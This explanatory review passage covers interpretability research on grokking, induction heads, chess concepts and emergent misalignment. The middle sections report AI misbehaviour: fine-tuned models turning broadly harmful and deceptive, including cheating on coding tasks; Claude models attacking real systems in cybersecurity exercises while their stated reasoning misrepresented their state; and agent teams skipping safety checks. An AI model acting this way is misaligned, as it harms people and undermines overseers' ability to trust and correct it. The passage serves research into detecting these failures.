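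To find out which concepts mattered to the network's judgement of a position, the researchers also fitted a formula at each checkpoint. It predicted the network's estimate of who would win from the values of several concepts. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps and little until 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights for individual pieces had come close to the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen.

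The network's choice of opening moves changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps it had almost no preference. Over roughly the next 35,000 steps it adopted the standard openings. Its preference for moving the king's pawn two squares developed over about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, studied games between versions from different checkpoints before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. The version from 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly and beat the earlier one in all 100 games. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. One expert's impressions are weak evidence by themselves, but these match the order the formula gave.

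Different training runs can lead to different preferences. In one well-known chess opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to a reply called the Berlin defence. The other two gave it less than 8% and preferred a different reply that experts consider equally good. An account of one run may therefore not apply to another.

Like all probes, these could find only concepts people already have, and they do not show that the network uses those concepts. Their accuracy usually levelled off about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. Some of those patterns may be knowledge that people lack, like the concepts researchers later taught to grandmasters.

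Language models have no ready-made list of concepts like Stockfish's. Researchers can instead use a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, so that the same set of features describes all of them. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to Pythia-1B, an open language model with published checkpoints. Features that detected particular words were replaced by features for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A model can therefore keep changing internally while its test score stays the same.

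### A network that learned to add on a circle

The clearest account of a mechanism forming comes from a network that did only one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their version used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. They trained the transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

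The network soon got every training pair right but failed on new ones, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the finished network adds a and b:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each increase of 1 goes.
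2. It finds the point for a + b with two rules from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds the scores.

A 12-hour clock shows why the network needs more than one frequency. With k = 1, each hour is 30° around the circle, so 9 + 5 ends up at 60°, the position of 2. The right answer scores 1, but 3 scores 0.87, which is almost as high. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so the right answer still scores 1 but 3 scores −0.87. Across both frequencies, the right answer totals 2, 3 totals 0, and no wrong answer totals more than 1. The real network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

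Interventions confirmed this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Knowing the mechanism allowed them to measure its growth at earlier checkpoints. They calculated the *restricted loss* by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's output, to see how well the circular method worked alone. They calculated the *excluded loss* by removing only those frequencies and testing the network on its training pairs, to see how well it could do from memory. The training had three phases:

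- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned the training pairs and made almost no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, because the network was coming to rely on the circular method even for pairs it had memorised.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

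So the mechanism had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before it showed in the test scores. The likely cause is weight decay, the part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. The circular method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. The network never generalised without weight decay or a similar restraint. When it had enough training data, it learned the training pairs and the new pairs at the same time.

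Nanda and colleagues came close to deriving this small network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, which Havlík argues nobody can do for any network. But they needed the finished network's five frequencies to calculate both measures, so they could not have used the measures to foresee the jump the first time they trained it. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

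### The mathematics needed to recognise a mechanism

The researchers could read the network only because they already knew the mathematics. They found the frequencies with the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. Anyone unfamiliar with it would have seen thousands of numbers with no obvious order. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) considers this the most important lesson of the work and one that most people miss.

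Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but when researchers applied the same Fourier transform, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, and their method looked much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this was the wrong transform. With the version that suits multiplication, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

The network was turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven numbers, from 0 to 6, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding 2 and 3 shows that their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 times 6 is 12, which is 7 + 5. The network's activations had contained this structure all along, but the earlier analysis could not reveal it.

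Networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. Anyone who finds a mechanism in one network should therefore check whether other networks use it too.

### Induction heads and early warnings

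Language models also acquire a simple copying ability abruptly. If "Zadie Smith" appears in a text and "Zadie" appears again later, a model can predict "Smith" even if the name never appeared in its training data. An attention head is one of several attention operations that a layer runs side by side. This copying ability needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Smith" is marked as following "Zadie". When "Zadie" appears again, the second, an induction head, uses this record to find "Smith" and copy it.

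*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a task of this kind in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. The ability appeared suddenly, but at different times for different seeds. All the models with 160 million parameters or more acquired it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models usually acquired it earlier.

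To find out what had changed, the researchers took the first checkpoint with the ability and recorded which earlier words its attention heads drew on. They then imposed the patterns from 16 heads on the previous checkpoint, which recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint could already do almost everything the task required, but it couldn't find the right words to attend to.

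*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the previous-token head can give advance warning of the induction head. Howe trained 30 small two-layer language models, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language. An alarm went off when the previous-token head reached a set strength, typically 975 steps (about 15% of the training run) before the models could copy. The best alarm based on the ordinary loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

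Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn to copy, because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition, and none set off the alarm. He then designed another artificial language in which knowing the previous word was useful for other reasons. There, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour.

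The 975-step interval was not constant either, and more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. Under this rule, if the alarm went off at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times in advance, and all five new runs fell within it. Five runs are a small test, but the result is more convincing than a formula fitted afterwards because the range was set beforehand.

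### How much of this works for current large models

The order in which the heads appear seems to hold in ordinary language models. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability in published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, another family of open models. These models have at most a few billion parameters, and each configuration has only one training run, so Howe could not use them to test his forecasts of individual runs.

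More complicated abilities can form in stages. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined OLMo-2 checkpoints on a task in which the model had to use labels given in its prompt. At their first checkpoints, models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters could both copy a repeated label. The larger model also usually withheld a label that had appeared only once, which the smaller one learned to do later. Only the larger model later learned to retrieve the right label for each class. Switching off one group of attention heads had opposite effects in the early and final versions of the larger model, so an intervention on a partly trained model may mislead people about how the finished one works.

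Evidence of delayed generalisation in larger models is mixed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that it happens in ordinary pre-training, but at different times for different groups of data, which a single overall curve would hide. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), by contrast, researchers continued training a model on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It solved about 98% of problems of familiar kinds but still scored 0% on the kind they had held back. They ran this experiment only once, but the result is a good reason not to assume that longer training alone will make a model generalise.

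Developers can also try to predict abilities from scores and losses, without knowing the mechanism. How well this works depends heavily on the task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that a simple trend fitted only 39% of the cases reviewed, and that small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of open models and used it to predict their later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. This is a useful improvement, but the method needs a test for the ability and earlier scores on that test.

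*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method for predicting when models will begin to succeed at a task on which small models still do no better than chance. The method requires people to identify the task in advance. The researchers gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear sooner, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. They fitted their formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and used it to predict when models with 7 billion and 13 billion would begin to succeed.

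Loss may be a better guide to a model's abilities than size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. This rule may be less reliable near the point where an ability first appears, because Zhao and colleagues found that models trained in the same way can still succeed or fail there. Even if the rule holds, a developer can't use it to predict the abilities of a model that reaches a record low loss, because no earlier model has reached that loss.

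Forecasts based on mechanisms might eventually solve this problem, but Howe lists several obstacles to using his method on the largest models. Nobody knows the early signs of most abilities that developers worry about. Developers usually train one large model at a time, so they cannot calibrate an alarm on 30 similar runs. They also have no comparable models in which they have blocked the ability, so they cannot measure false alarms. Howe suggests building a collection of such blocked models, which would be possible in principle at any size.

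*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes forecasting model behaviour as a branch of interpretability, and still uses induction heads as its case study of sudden change. A developer of a large model can usefully check the scoring, test many checkpoints and train probes for abilities it already suspects. It cannot yet count on the model's internals for warning of an ability that nobody has thought to look for. A model can also acquire unexpected behaviours after pre-training, when developers fine-tune it on a narrow task, so that stage needs watching too.

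## Finding the cause of an unexpected behaviour

Developers often learn about a strange behaviour only when a user or tester runs into it, after the training that caused it has finished. The cause may lie in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a specialised set of examples. If the developer has kept copies of the model from before and after the suspected training, an investigator can work in this order:

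1. Reproduce the behaviour by asking the same questions many times, and record how often it occurs.
2. Vary the prompts or the training examples, one thing at a time, to see what the behaviour depends on.
3. Run the earlier and later copies on the same questions and record the activations of both.
4. Look for a feature or concept vector that differs between them.
5. Add the difference to the earlier copy and remove it from the later one. If it causes the behaviour, the behaviour should appear in the earlier copy and stop in the later one.

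The explanation should then predict cases that the investigator did not use to find it, such as new questions, different training data or another model. Many features shift during any fine-tuning, so a long enough search will find one that fits by chance. The same problem arises when an investigator tries many layers for a probe.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they praised dictators and recommended crimes. Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had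 selected, but 6% of responses to 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Because the rate depends so much on the questions, it is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were asked.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the problem. When the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests to say the user wanted it for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared. It seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever was answering.

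In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

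Wang and colleagues also found misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they took this as a hint that training was drawing on something already in the model.

### What changed inside the model

To find what caused the misalignment, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the change in each feature's average activation. They then took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and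 subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character to get round its rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Wang and colleagues think that the model learned to imitate many characters during pre-training. Imitating a bad character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits. Some models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

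The change in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. Their experiments with mixed data are a better test. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature rose substantially even though the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

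After further fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Retraining can apparently suppress misaligned answers without stopping the model from writing insecure code.

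Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy investigation. They already knew which behaviour to look for, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing models that differed only by a brief fine-tuning. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone who did not know what was wrong would have had to read through that list and recognise them.

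### The same difference in separately trained models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made the same kind of comparison in four other, open models and found similar differences. Adding a single feature to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering also brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

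Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found that separately fine-tuned models had acquired similar directions for misalignment, and used this similarity to suppress the behaviour across models. Nadaf measured the similarity of such directions in independently trained models as 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a chance baseline.

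Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same parts of the network produce this direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they computed a concept vector for misalignment from misaligned and aligned answers to 50 questions. They then moved the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and measured how far this pushed the activations along the direction.

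Out of 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three copies. Random lists of five would share even one head less than once in 1,000 tries, although heads just below the layer being traced may have had an advantage in every copy. The researchers then replaced each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and asked nine questions that they had not used to find the heads:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
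|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This meets the standard of predicting new cases, though nine questions is a small sample and the medical result is much weaker than the others. The heads are only part of the cause, since between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned. All three copies came from the same original model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a different model would use similar heads.

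### Why the narrow lesson spreads

None of this explains why training on one subject strengthens a general character when the model could have learned only to write bad code. Nadaf distinguishes two accounts. In the *inference* account, the examples are evidence about their author. Someone who writes competent code with hidden flaws is probably malicious, so the model shifts towards imitating a malicious author on every subject. In the *accumulation* account, the wider change is a side effect of adjusting the weights, because some of the weights that help the model write bad code also affect its other behaviour.

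The security-course control supports the inference account, because the code was nearly the same and only the implied intention differed. But when Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the model's answers did not show the expected difference. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first adjustment of the weights pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers in the insecure case, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared.

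Nadaf also looked for the general character before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical text after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to give such advice without becoming more broadly misaligned. Adding the directions to the untouched model gave cleaner evidence, raising misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

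A general change may be easier to learn than a narrow one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, cites a finding that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower training loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no convincing case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This again suggests that much of the outcome depends on what the model had already learned.

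Some researchers doubt that a change of character is the right description. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had that training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It also describes an experiment that could decide the matter, in which researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as each character would. If the assistant still became harmful, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.

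*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that a leading theory of personas does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can explain everything the model does. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because different sets of bad advice led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of them. The inference account still fits more of the evidence than its rival, particularly Nadaf's finding that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects increases misalignment. But researchers need to repeat the security-course control in more models before anyone relies on it.

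### Investigating real incidents

Investigators of a real incident start with a transcript and may not know which training to suspect. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had set up the exercises incorrectly. In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents by saying that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because it was based on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

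In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The investigators wanted to know whether this accurately described its internal state. They first showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

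They then edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time in either case, so its stated doubts had little effect on what it did. When they added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never carried out its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

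The evidence from the model's activations was weaker. The investigators used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations from 234 steps in which the model had called its surroundings simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the description indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text did not. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool describes a genuine simulation as real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. With it, the investigators found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, and at 8.2% in comparable text.

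Some descriptions also presented the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this could be a fair summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. It considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, and only a weak sign that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, and the replays are much better evidence of what the model would do, although Anthropic warns that the edits may have made its behaviour unrepresentative.

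The replays also showed that similar attacks had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. More evidence that the target was real barely changed how often it continued the attack. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Someone who had studied only Mythos 5 might have tried to fix Opus 4.7 by making the exercise look more realistic, which would not have worked.

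Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It compared the finished Mythos 5 with another version that had branched off partway through training and received more exercises in behaving properly, such as stopping when a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the finished model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Leaving out some of these exercises probably made the finished model more biased than it would have been. But the omission doesn't explain where the bias came from, because the earlier version both came from had already scored about 5.2.

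Interpretability tools have been more useful when they led investigators to something they could check directly. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that descriptions of the model's activations helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

### When the cause lies between models

All these investigations look for a cause inside one model. When many models interact, a pattern may form that none of them would produce alone. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) demonstrated this with a game. In each round, two randomly paired copies of a model each chose a letter from a list. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each copy could see its last five rounds, but its instructions did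 not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds of play across the group.

Some letters won more often than others. When the only choices were M and Q, copies that had not yet played showed no significant preference, yet the groups still favoured M. The researchers traced this to how the copies responded to past rounds. After one history, a copy chose M with a probability of 0.848, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. These differences made M more common, so copies that played later met it more often and were more likely to adopt it.

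The unequal responses are a property of the model, so the explanation lies at least partly in the model. But no copy starts out with the group's preference, so testing one copy without any history would miss it. An investigator would need to know which histories arise during play, and only the interactions can produce those.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may just be repeating published research. They described the game to 14 models, most of which recognised it as a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models assumed they had only one partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group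 would never have agreed. The objection weakens the claim that agreement arose spontaneously, but is much less of a problem for the group's bias, because knowing the theory of the game would not give a model a reason to prefer M to Q.

Groups of agents can also do worse than single agents at tasks where safety matters. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote programs to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target in the instructions. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by a team of nine agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by one agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so tests of a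 single agent were a poor guide to how a team would behave.

The agents in a team and the agent that worked alone were copies of the same model, so comparing their weights would not explain why they behaved differently. The researchers instead varied how the team was organised. Agents in teams checked the finished program less often and were more likely to ignore problems outside their own part of the work. Reviewing one another's code did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the authority to enforce them.

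## Teaching people what only the model knows

Machine-unique knowledge (M − H in Kim's two circles) usually has no name, so nobody can train a probe to look for it. To pass it on, researchers must find a candidate without knowing in advance what they are looking for, check that it is useful and new, and then teach it to somebody.

The fullest attempt so far concerns chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had taught itself and human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It has to help someone who learns it get better at a task, and it should contain nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who learns what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds.

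### Finding a plan without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the search uses these estimates to explore continuations and choose one. The search also keeps statistics on the lines of play it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero often chooses one line over another because of some concept, and that this concept appears as a direction in the network's activations.

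They wrote this as an optimisation problem. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, let z⁻ₜ be its activations after t moves of a rejected line, and let v be the unknown concept vector. The problem is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

The dot means the same calculation as a linear probe's score. T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. The researchers tried to leave out everything irrelevant by keeping this sum small, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. A line can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and for those cases they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

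Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros meets every condition. A working version needs a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the layer has only two activations:

| Moves played | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0). With it, the chosen line scores 1.5 and the other line 0.5 after one move, and they score 2 and 1 after two. The second activation gets no weight because it is higher in the chosen line after one move but lower after two.

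Each layer the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, so many different vectors could separate a single pair of lines. To narrow down the vectors, the researchers also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off later. They took their positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

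In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people already have. For the presence of particular pieces, the conditions held in about 99% of unseen cases, and ten examples were often enough to find the vector. For concepts from Stockfish, the conventional chess program, the conditions held in about 76% of cases. When the researchers added vectors for known strategic themes to AlphaZero's activations, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This is good evidence that the method can find concepts AlphaZero uses, although the intervention tested only known concepts, not the new ones.

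### Keeping what is teachable and new

The search produced many vectors that represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove them.

The researchers used the teachability filter to test whether another network could learn the concept from examples. For each vector, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that picked the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

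A stronger teacher might improve a student with any set of positions, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. With the prototypes, 50 passes through a small set of examples could achieve what would have taken a student 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

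The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. They then scored each concept vector:

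novelty(v) = min_β ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖².

The hᵢ are directions from the human games, and the aᵢ are the same number of directions from AlphaZero's games. Each term is the error left after rebuilding v as closely as possible from one set of directions. If the human directions leave an error of 0.3 and AlphaZero's leave 0.1, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

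The score measures what grandmasters play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster could understand an idea well but rarely use it, because human players have limited time and energy and often prefer a safe move, or one that will confuse a human opponent. AlphaZero trained against itself, so nothing in its training encouraged either preference.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have each won some kind of world championship. Kramnik had also co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, so he already knew its play well.

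Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept to them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
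|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | |

The counts come from the 2025 version, which lists 15 final puzzles for the fourth grandmaster. That makes the final score 47%, but this version still gives the preprint's 6-point improvement.

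One player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four on puzzles about a concept that involves giving up something obvious for a long-term advantage. In one puzzle, the player wanted to put a bishop on a good square immediately. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the player had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves a weakness near Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses.

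In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare the advance of a pawn in front of its own king. The player called the pawn's advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. When they compared the new concept with named ones, they found the strongest links with space and with recapturing pieces. Those links help a little, but no one could learn the concept from them, and if the player did learn it, he did so without anyone being able to say what it is.

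Players did not learn other concepts, including one that involved using extra space instead of winning back a lost pawn. One player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles for this concept but not in a later one. There, the player rejected the right pawn move because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as weak.

### How much the grandmasters' scores show

All four players improved, but the first accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but 0.12 looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.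 This still suggests a real improvement, but much less strongly.

The study also had no control group, and the players solved different puzzles before and after the lesson. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, which rules out deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by training some of the grandmasters on random positions from AlphaZero's games, the control they used for their student networks, or by testing each player on a concept that the player had not studied.

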